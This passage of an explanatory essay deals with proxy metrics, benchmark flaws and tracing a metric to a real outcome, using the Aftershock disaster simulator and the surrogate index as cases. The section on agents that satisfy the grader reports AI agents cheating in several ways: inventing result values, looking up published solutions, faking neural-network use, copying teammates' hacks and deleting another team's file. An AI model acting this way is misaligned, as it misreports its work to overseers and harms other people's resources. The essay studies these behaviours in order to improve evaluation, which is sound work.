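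Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both draw their tasks from the histories of software projects, so a model that remembers many public fixes could do well on both. Similarly, Braintrust's two scorers for search commands made the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found reporting problems in all ten benchmarks they assessed, so readers can't rely on developers to provide the information needed to spot shared flaws.

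### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

In the cases so far, the benchmark was at fault, but an agent can also look for a way to pass without doing the work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from tasks that require reproducing a scientific result by running the original code. When the code wouldn't run, one agent wrote invented values into the program.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan put online in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, and reaching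 a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

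In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is the harmful kind of decoupling, because free space increased but the other team lost its file.

Gray Swan's figures are the share of runs with cheating, whether or not the cheating helped, in scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so they can't be used to work out how much to subtract from a benchmark score. To find how much a score is inflated, somebody has to check the runs counted as successes.

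*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security challenges. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The grader checks only the text, so an agent that finds it in a published solution also passes. Each model tried every challenge under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. A language model, a program and finally a human reviewer checked the transcripts for cheating.

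Under neutral instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Of about 210 passes, about 78 involved cheating. The models cheated or tried to in 33% of all runs, or about 167, so more than half of those runs did not pass.

Telling the agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. With the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still had at least one success that involved cheating, and four models cheated more under some anti-cheating instructions than without them.

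"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this. The neutral instructions didn't forbid web searches, and the agents had a search tool, so an agent that looked up a solution broke no rule it knew of. Kouremetis's 37% is a better measure of how much the score overstates hacking skill than of dishonesty, because a pass from a published solution is no evidence of that skill, whatever the agent was told. Even for that purpose the figure may be too high, since some of the agents might have solved the challenge themselves if they hadn't found the answer first.

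Audits of the same benchmark can produce very different rates. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from these challenges. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while the other audit's is a share of passes, and the agents may not have had the same tools. NIST warns that its rates describe what its tool detected, not how the models behave in general. The UK AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

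*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately builds shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, without needing a judge. The method reliably counts only these planted shortcuts, so an agent that finds a different one could still pass as honest.

### Why an optimiser would have kept the guard

Ademolu rejected the guard after reading the engine's code. Increasingly, programs make such decisions. An automated optimiser edits an agent, runs the new version, and keeps the edit if the score goes up. As Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out in *Veritas* (2026), the loop's only evidence that an attempt succeeded is the grader's verdict, so if the grader has a flaw, the loop optimises the agent to exploit it.

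An optimiser that edited Aftershock's agents using only the conformance rate would favour the guard, because agents with it would score higher in every world where the agent orders an impossible repair. More runs would only make that result more certain. Ademolu rejected the guard because the engine refuses these orders anyway, but the rate doesn't reflect this. Even an optimiser that could read the engine's code would have no reason to act on this fact, since its only goal is the score.

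Obvious safeguards wouldn't help much. Also requiring the optimiser to keep the number of lives saved from falling wouldn't rule out the guard, because the guard doesn't reduce that number. Taking cost into account would favour the guard over the stronger model, which raised conformance with the repair rule slightly less and made each run more expensive.

The developer suzuke reports a small case in which an AI agent had to write and train a neural network to play Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. A loop ran each version and kept it if its win rate improved. The agent skipped the training and wrote an ordinary search program, which had a weighted win rate of 99.3%, so the loop recorded progress. The agent did this without seeing the grader's code.

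Suzuke then had the grader give zero to any version that trained for less than 30 seconds or never used its network. The agent got around the second rule by consulting the network once and ignoring the answer, so suzuke raised the required number of uses. After that, the best version had a win rate of 26.7%. Suzuke concludes that rules worked in code but not in prompts, although the first version of the code rule on network use also failed. The 99.3% win rate was real, but it wasn't evidence of a trained network, which was what suzuke wanted.

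Optimisers often let agents see earlier attempts, which can increase cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, so a bad edit may recur if the optimiser rejects it but leaves it in the shared record.

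Training on a flawed score doesn't always teach a model to cheat. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to train a small model to cheat at Wordle, a word-guessing game. The training rewarded the model for collecting coloured clues as well as, or instead of, solving the puzzle quickly. None of the attempts taught it to cheat, and some made it a better player. Two of the trained versions solved 66.5% and 68.0% of their games, compared with 57.5% before training.

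With the milder scoring rules, cheating scored only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well, and the easiest way to a higher score was to get better at the game. The author finally produced a cheating model by having it imitate a program that collected clues. It solved more games than the original (64.5% against 53.0%), but it took so many guesses that a score that also counts speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207. This is one small model in one small game, but it suggests that an optimiser is likely to find a false gain if the gain is large and easy to reach. The gain from the guard is both if the optimiser may edit code, but an optimiser that could change only the prompts couldn't have added the guard.

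### Which runs the auditors checked

None of these audits shows how often agent scores overstate the work overall, because nobody has taken a random sample of benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues chose popular ones, and most of the other audits look at a single benchmark, often one that people already suspected.

The choice of runs also determines which errors an audit can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Such an audit can find good work that the grader rejected, but not bad work that it accepted. The same is true of the reviews in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), in which two language models read failed airline runs and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was to blame. METR instead reviewed mostly patches that had passed. The error rates from the two kinds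 of audit can't be added together because they are shares of different groups.

Most of the models tested are old by now. The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the comparison with the do-nothing agent used GPT-4o. Later models may write code that maintainers accept more often, but they may also be better at finding gaps in a grader. Of the figures here, only Gray Swan's cover models that people use in December 2026, and they vary so much between models that readers can learn little about any particular one from an older audit's average.

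### Scores that do track results

Failing a benchmark's tests can be stronger evidence about a patch than passing them. METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. So a project very probably wouldn't merge a patch that fails the SWE-bench Verified tests. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and because 27 issues are few enough that the true share with wrongly rejected patches could be several times higher.

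The score also gave some indication of which models were better. Both the test score and the maintainers' merge rate rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the gains came at different times. METR says explicitly that it isn't advising against using benchmarks to compare models. Its evidence that the test score rises faster than the merge rate is weak, and the difference is no longer significant when only the leading model at each time is counted.

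Benchmark builders can prevent some of the errors. After Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, its overestimate of agents' performance fell by 33 points. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trust a benchmark's grader on a task only if it passes several tests. Depending on the benchmark, they give it a correct solution, an empty attempt, and attempts missing one step or one line. They also delete a check from the grader and grade these attempts again. If no verdict changes, the attempts can't show whether that check works.

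OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks for the benchmark and keep them private, though this is more expensive. The tests in a public project were written to confirm one particular fix, so they often reject other correct fixes. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, experts in each field write the tasks, and trained reviewers judge the work as a whole. This removes two of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, since a model is unlikely to have seen the answers and a reviewer can accept an unexpected solution.

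Better design makes it more plausible that a score predicts real results, but OpenAI offers no data showing that GDPval scores do. METR suspects that benchmarks of this kind, including the GDPval variant GDPval-AA, also overstate how useful agents are in people's daily work. Settling that would take data like Zito and colleagues had for their recommendation system, with both the proxy and the outcome measured for each of hundreds of changes.

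## How do you trace a metric to an outcome before optimising it?

Few developers have an archive of hundreds of past changes, especially for a metric they have just invented. But a software agent's environment is a program, so a developer can often read the code to see how a decision leads to a result. Ademolu rejected the guard this way. Before working on any of the other ideas for tuning Aftershock, Ademolu had read-only AI agents check whether moving the metric it targeted would change a real outcome.

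Other teams could turn this way of working into a procedure:

1. Name the outcome.
2. Write down the path from the metric to the outcome, with the line of code or the human step behind each link.
3. Find out what the system already does without the change.
4. Count in existing logs how often the fault occurs that the change would fix.
5. Predict how much the outcome will change.
6. Run both versions on the same starting worlds and report the metric and the outcome together.
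7. Keep the raw record of what the agent attempted.
8. Ship the change, make it optional or drop it.

Reading and counting cost much less than test runs, so it makes sense to do them first.

### Naming the outcome

Ademolu advises deciding what "better" means before building anything. Aftershock scored lives and cost separately from the start, but the main measure of efficiency in the later tuning was lives saved per dollar of model fees.

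A ratio such as lives saved per dollar can mislead. The society saves 103.2 lives for $0.042, or about 2,460 lives per dollar. The five small models without the auction save only 75.6 lives but cost $0.016 a run, or about 4,700 lives per dollar. By this measure, the version that saves the fewest people is nearly twice as good as the society. The hand-written scripts have no model fees, so their score is infinite. A team that cares about both lives and money should keep them as separate outcomes, for instance by setting a minimum number of lives and looking for the cheapest version that meets it.

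### Writing down the path

For each link in the path, somebody should be able to point to the line of code, or the person, that makes it hold. Ademolu skipped four ideas and describes three of them. One was to make the agents submit fewer redundant bids to the auction, but the auction already ignores those bids harmlessly, so reducing them would not have saved lives. Shorter answers might have saved a little in fees, but that is a different outcome with its own path. Another idea was to sort work by deadline, which would have fixed a kind of failure that almost never happened. The third was to try different temperature settings, based on a cost figure that turned out to be wrong.

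A path from a metric to an outcome can look complete until someone asks how a particular link works. In an early version of Aftershock, the large model qwen3-max wrote down lessons after each run, and the system added them to the agents' next briefing. Results got worse in paired runs, even though better-informed agents should save more lives. Ademolu attributes this to the lessons being about things the agents had no way to express as decisions. Ademolu gives no figures, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests checking which field of the agent's decision the new information should change.

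### What the system already does

The guard failed this check because the engine was already refusing the impossible repairs. The same check ruled out a money-saving plan.

Model providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Over a run, the incident commander reads 31,900 tokens and writes 2,300. Each of its prompts contains 941 tokens of fixed instructions and about 160 describing the current situation. Ademolu estimates that fixed text makes up about 85% of the prompt tokens and 60% of the total cost across all six agents.

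Many providers cache the opening of a prompt and charge less when it repeats. Ademolu tested for this discount by sending the same opening of about 1,600 tokens three times in a row to each of two Qwen models, and the provider charged full price every time. Rearranging the prompts to benefit from caching would therefore have saved nothing, and the only way to pay less was to send less text.

### Counting the fault in old logs

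*Build the ruler first* (Ademolu, 2026) describes the most promising of about 44 ideas, a redesigned auction with a predicted gain of 10 to 15 lives per run. Aftershock's auction either fills an incident's whole request or allocates nothing. Suppose two ambulances are left and the most urgent incident needs three. It gets none, and a less urgent incident that needs two gets both, which Ademolu calls a priority inversion. The redesigned auction would have let the urgent incident receive the two remaining ambulances.

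The redesign can save lives only if priority inversions happen, so Ademolu wrote a program to count them in recorded runs.

| World | Runs | Lost requests | Priority inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9 | 59 | 0 |
| Smaller pools | 6 | 74 | 0 |
| Only two units in every pool | 5 | 794 | 6 |

Even in the harshest world, fewer than 1% of the lost requests were inversions. Far more often the pool was empty, so a better auction would not have helped. Ademolu dropped the redesign without building it.

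A count of zero doesn't prove the true rate is zero. If 5% of lost requests in the default world were inversions, a sample of 59 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). This assumes the losses are independent, which they probably aren't, so 5% is only a rough upper limit on the rate. With six or seven losses per run, a 5% rate would mean one inversion every three runs. Fixing each inversion would then have to save about 30 lives to gain even 10 per run, which is hard to believe when a whole run saves about 100.

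The case is weaker in the harshest world. It had 1.2 inversions per run, so fixing each one would have to save about 8 lives to reach the predicted gain. I wouldn't rule that out from the count alone.

A count of zero may also mean that the counter is broken. The first version of Ademolu's counter could never have reported an inversion because of the order in which the auction settles requests. A code review caught the mistake, and the six inversions in the harshest world show that the rebuilt counter can detect them. A team whose logs contain no examples could add an invented one and check that the counter reports it.

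Ademolu had also misread the auction's records when drawing contested requests on the simulator's map. If several incidents had won ambulances, the map linked the losing incident to the first winner the program found, even when the auction's ruling listed a different one. A counter with the same error would compare the wrong priorities.

Such a count also helps a team decide whether to run a full test, as long as the team sets the threshold beforehand. Zhang, Kweon and Han, for example, required catchable violations in at least 15% of episodes.

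### Predicting the effect, then measuring it

Aftershock's agents use a fixed text format, but Qwen's models also support native function calling, in which the developer describes each possible action as a tool and the model responds with structured calls to those tools. About 30% of the hackathon's marks were for sophisticated use of Qwen's programming interfaces, so Ademolu had a reason to add function calling whether or not it helped the city.

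A team could predict most of the result with simple arithmetic. The tool descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 450 for the text instructions they replace. The system sends them with each of about 240 calls, so a run uses roughly

240 × (1,000 − 450) = 132,000

extra tokens. The path to higher cost is therefore clear. A path to more lives is harder to find, because the agents choose from the same actions and the same auction settles their requests.

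Ademolu ran both versions on the five standard seeds.

| Measure per run | Text format | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 103.2 | 98.2 |
| Missions failed | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cost | $0.042 | $0.083 |
| Time | 120 seconds | 297 seconds |

Ademolu describes the difference in lives saved as noise. It may be, but five worlds are too few to establish that function calling is harmless. It saved fewer lives in four worlds and more in one, and a standard 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −16 to +6 lives. The decision doesn't depend on whether the difference is noise, because nothing in the results suggests a gain that would justify twice the cost.

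Ademolu also calculated that deleting every tool description would still leave the cost at about $0.069 a run, so function calling stayed in the program as an option. For an assistant that makes only a few calls per task, the extra tokens would hardly matter, and Ademolu thinks the feature would be well worth having.

The team can also use a numerical prediction to work out how many runs it needs. If the predicted effect is too small to detect at a reasonable price, a five-world test will be inconclusive, and the team has to rely on its reading of the code or drop the idea.

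### A gain of 21% that was really 16%

With caching ruled out, Ademolu shortened the fixed instructions. The trimmed version describes the decision format on one line and states each rule once, but keeps all the agents' options. The commander's instructions shrank from 941 to 835 tokens. Ademolu again ran both versions on five paired seeds.

| Measure | Full prompt | Shorter prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
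| Cost per run | $0.0411 | $0.0353 | −14% |
| Lives saved | 103.6 | 107.6 | +4.0, not significant |
| Lives per dollar | 2,522 | 3,046 | +21% |
| Conformance rate | 0.916 | 0.879 | −0.037, *p* = 0.375 |

The 21% combines the fall in cost with the rise in lives. To separate them, hold lives at the original 103.6 and change only the cost:

(103.6 / 0.0353) / (103.6 / 0.0411) = 0.0411 / 0.0353 ≈ 1.16

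The cheaper prompt by itself raises lives per dollar by about 16%. The rise in lives from 103.6 to 107.6 adds a factor of about 1.04, and 1.16 × 1.04 gives the reported 1.21. Ademolu dismisses the fall in conformance because it wasn't significant. The rise in lives wasn't significant either, so by the same standard it shouldn't count towards the headline figure, and 16% is the better-supported claim.

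The saving is also about twice what would be expected from the published figures. The commander's instructions shrank by 11%, and fixed text accounts for about 60% of the cost, so a similar cut for every agent would save about 7%. The other five agents may have had shorter instructions, so that removing the same text cut a larger share, but Ademolu gives no figures for them. The difference is worth investigating because the agents might, for example, have started to write shorter answers or make fewer decisions, and either could affect the city.

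Ademolu shipped the shorter prompt and made a note to watch the conformance rate. That seems reasonable, though the possible loss of 0.037 is about a quarter of the gain from the written playbook.

### Keeping the record, then deciding

Ademolu could look for priority inversions in old runs because the record of each tick contains every request and ruling. If the program had saved only the successful requests, nobody could have worked out what had been requested for the losing incidents. A guard should likewise log each attempt before blocking it.

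Aftershock's main decisions show how the evidence leads to different choices.

| Change | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Written playbook | Higher conformance in all five worlds, no sign of fewer lives saved | Ship |
| Shorter prompt | 14% cheaper | Ship |
| Stronger infrastructure model | Higher conformance, no detectable gain in lives, 33% dearer | Make optional |
| Function calling | Twice the cost, no sign of more lives saved | Make optional |
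| Auction redesign | Almost no priority inversions to fix | Drop |
| Guard on repairs | The engine already refuses them | Drop |
| Fewer redundant bids | The auction already ignores them | Drop |

Ademolu never built the dropped changes, so we don't know how often the screening rejects a good one. A larger team could estimate this by occasionally building and testing a rejected change.

It also helps to write down what would be a reason to revisit a decision. Priority inversions are rare partly because Aftershock's agents don't request more units than they need. A new model that requested too many could make inversions common, and rerunning the counter would reveal this.

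### When the path runs through people

When a company changes how its website recommends videos, viewers decide whether to keep subscribing, so the company can't learn the effect by reading code. It can wait six months to see who still subscribes, or try to forecast that from what viewers do in the first weeks.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measurements into a forecast of the long-term outcome. The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records each person's short-term measurements and whether they received the treatment. The other records the same measurements and the long-term outcome for different people, and needn't include any treatment.

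The researchers use the second dataset to build a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measurements. They then apply this model to everyone in the experiment. The average forecast for the treated group, minus the average forecast for the control group, is the estimated long-term effect. If the experiment tests smaller school classes, for instance, and the model is linear, the estimate is

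*b*₁ × (effect on mathematics scores) + *b*₂ × (effect on reading scores)

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ describe how strongly each score predicts the outcome, such as finishing school.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They had nine years of data from an experiment in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. They set the Riverside outcomes aside and built the forecasting model using data on 13,725 people in three other places.

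| Estimate of the programme's average effect | Employment rate | Quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | +6.4 points | +$249 |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | +6.1 points | +$239 |
| Simple average over the first six quarters | +11.7 points | +$327 |

The simple average was much too high because the programme's effect faded over time. The surrogate index came close to the nine-year result with only six quarters of data. But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the right answer. With only one quarter of data, the index would have put the gain in employment at 1.1 points. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies, so that later researchers know how much short-term data they need for a given kind of programme.

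The method depends on three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random once the researchers account for people's characteristics. The short-term measurements must satisfy Prentice's condition, which means that knowing who got the treatment adds nothing to a forecast based on them. And a given set of short-term results must predict the same outcome in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that researchers can't tell from the two datasets alone whether these assumptions hold, since neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

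Hidden differences between people can also make the forecast wrong. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, give the example of free time, which makes people both more active this week and more likely to stay for months. A model fitted to such data would overestimate how much the company gains by making people more active. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company could then increase short-term engagement while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index to deal with the same problem.

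The surrogate index has nevertheless worked well in some commercial settings. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on the index soon became indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. The researchers also used the index to choose which customers to target. Choosing customers by revenue over the first one to six months instead did no detectably better than the company's existing practice.

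### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can look at how each candidate proxy moved when the outcome moved. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* uses 307 tests from a large recommendation system and defines the quality of a proxy as

*r* / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here *r* is the correlation across experiments between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in one experiment, and signal is how much the proxy's true effects vary between experiments.

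The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, but eight times as much noise as signal. Its quality is 0.9 / √9, or 0.30. Proxy B has a correlation of only 0.5, but equal noise and signal, so its quality is 0.5 / √2, or 0.35, making it the better choice. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth. A's quality rises to 0.67 and B's to 0.48, so A becomes the better choice.

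Zito and colleagues built a proxy from about 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 from the following six months. When the long-term outcome changed significantly, the proxy detected a change 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term value of the outcome. The proxy never showed a significant change in the wrong direction in these experiments, and this happened in under 1% of cases in their other analyses.

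They still recommend trying larger or longer experiments before developing a proxy. Once a company uses one, they advise keeping some users on a version of the product without any of the changes launched because of the proxy. Comparing these users with everyone else shows whether the changes improved the real outcome. Zito and colleagues also refit their proxy every five or six months.

Even a large archive of past experiments may contain less evidence about a proxy than it seems to. Validating a proxy is circular, because it relies on the same slow and noisy outcome that the proxy is meant to replace. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) covers 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. Only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the outcome reflected real effects. A few experiments also carried so much weight that, for a typical proxy, the archive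 provided only as much evidence as about ten equally informative experiments.

Another difficulty is that chance differences between groups of customers can move the proxy and the outcome together. The usual remedy is to estimate this shared error and subtract it, but Provenzano found that doing so can make the best proxy harder to pick, and uses two candidate proxies to show why.

| | Covariance of true effects | Shared error | Observed total |
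|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proxy B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A is better, but the correction shrinks its lead from 0.8 to 0.2. The correction removes the bias but leaves the uncertainty from having few experiments. To rank the two as reliably as before, the company would need an estimate four times as precise, which would take sixteen times as many experiments.

Provenzano ran simulations based on the archive, in which the uncorrected method ranked 82% of pairs correctly and the most aggressive correction ranked 64% correctly. The uncorrected method did better because proxies with more shared error also tended to follow the outcome better. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and did worse than most of the corrections. Tests on real experiments broadly agreed, but none of the individual differences between methods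 was significant. The result is a reason to check before applying a correction, but it comes from one company, so it doesn't justify avoiding corrections.

Provenzano recommends testing a proxy by making each decision with data from one half of the customers and measuring its benefit on the other half, and this advice applies more widely. Using the same customers for both raised the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method from 0.249 to 0.562.

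### Why a good proxy can fail on a new kind of change

Past experiments can only show how a metric and an outcome moved together under changes already tried. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* explicitly assumes that the effects of a new experiment come from the same distribution as those of the old ones.

Athey and colleagues describe a shop that has only run informative advertisements. People who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. If the shop then tries clickbait, clicks will rise without any increase in interest. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the shop's website, would reduce the error, because people who fall for clickbait tend to leave quickly.

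Sigerson and colleagues report a similar example from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A company might find that people who are active seven days after joining an experiment are also active after 60 days. It could then send everyone a notification every seven days. The notification would raise activity on day seven, but that increase would be of little use for predicting activity on day 60. The participants generally agreed that such forecasts work well only for experiments of the same kind.

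The guard would have been a new kind of change for Aftershock. Even if conformance and lives saved had risen together in 300 earlier changes to prompts and models, a forecast based on those changes would have wrongly predicted that the guard would save lives.

Long experiments are also unrepresentative. According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies tend to stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, especially if they are bad. Companies therefore have few long-term results for the most harmful changes, which are the most important ones to detect with a proxy.

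Still, most of the workshop's participants thought effects rarely change direction over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also covers 200 Netflix tests, concludes that running more and shorter tests is probably worth the loss of reliability.

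But the exceptions can matter a lot. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The workshop's participants concluded that nothing can fully replace a well-run long-term experiment.

### What strict tracing costs

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide a decision. The job-training study needed nine years of data, and a software team won't wait that long to approve a new prompt. The team has to use a proxy, but it can still check the early steps from metric to outcome and run a few long experiments to test the later ones.

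Other outcomes are so rare that a team might not get evidence that a safeguard prevents them until some have happened, which is unacceptable for fatal accidents. Counting faults in old logs doesn't help much either, because a fault that never occurred in 20 runs could still occur once in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable if the fault causes a small loss, but not if it kills someone. For fatal accidents, the team has to rely on the design of the safeguard and on tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation.

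People may also disagree about what the outcome is. Aftershock's "lives saved" is a number in a simulator, and Ademolu labels its figures for lives at risk as inferred and doesn't claim that the agents would do better than real emergency services. How far a team should trace a metric depends on the decision it has to make. Simulated lives are enough for choosing between two versions of a hackathon entry, but a city choosing software for its ambulances would need to trace further, because the simulated lives would themselves be a proxy.

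The most serious objection to strict tracing is that it can reject good ideas whose benefits take time to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group. A team that insisted on an improvement within its usual two-week test would have dropped the change.

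An outcome may also have little room to improve, as in Aftershock's ordinary disasters. It can help to test in a harder world or to measure an earlier step towards the outcome, such as how quickly ambulances arrive. A team can keep a promising change as an option, as Ademolu did with the stronger model, provided it doesn't present the better score as a better outcome.
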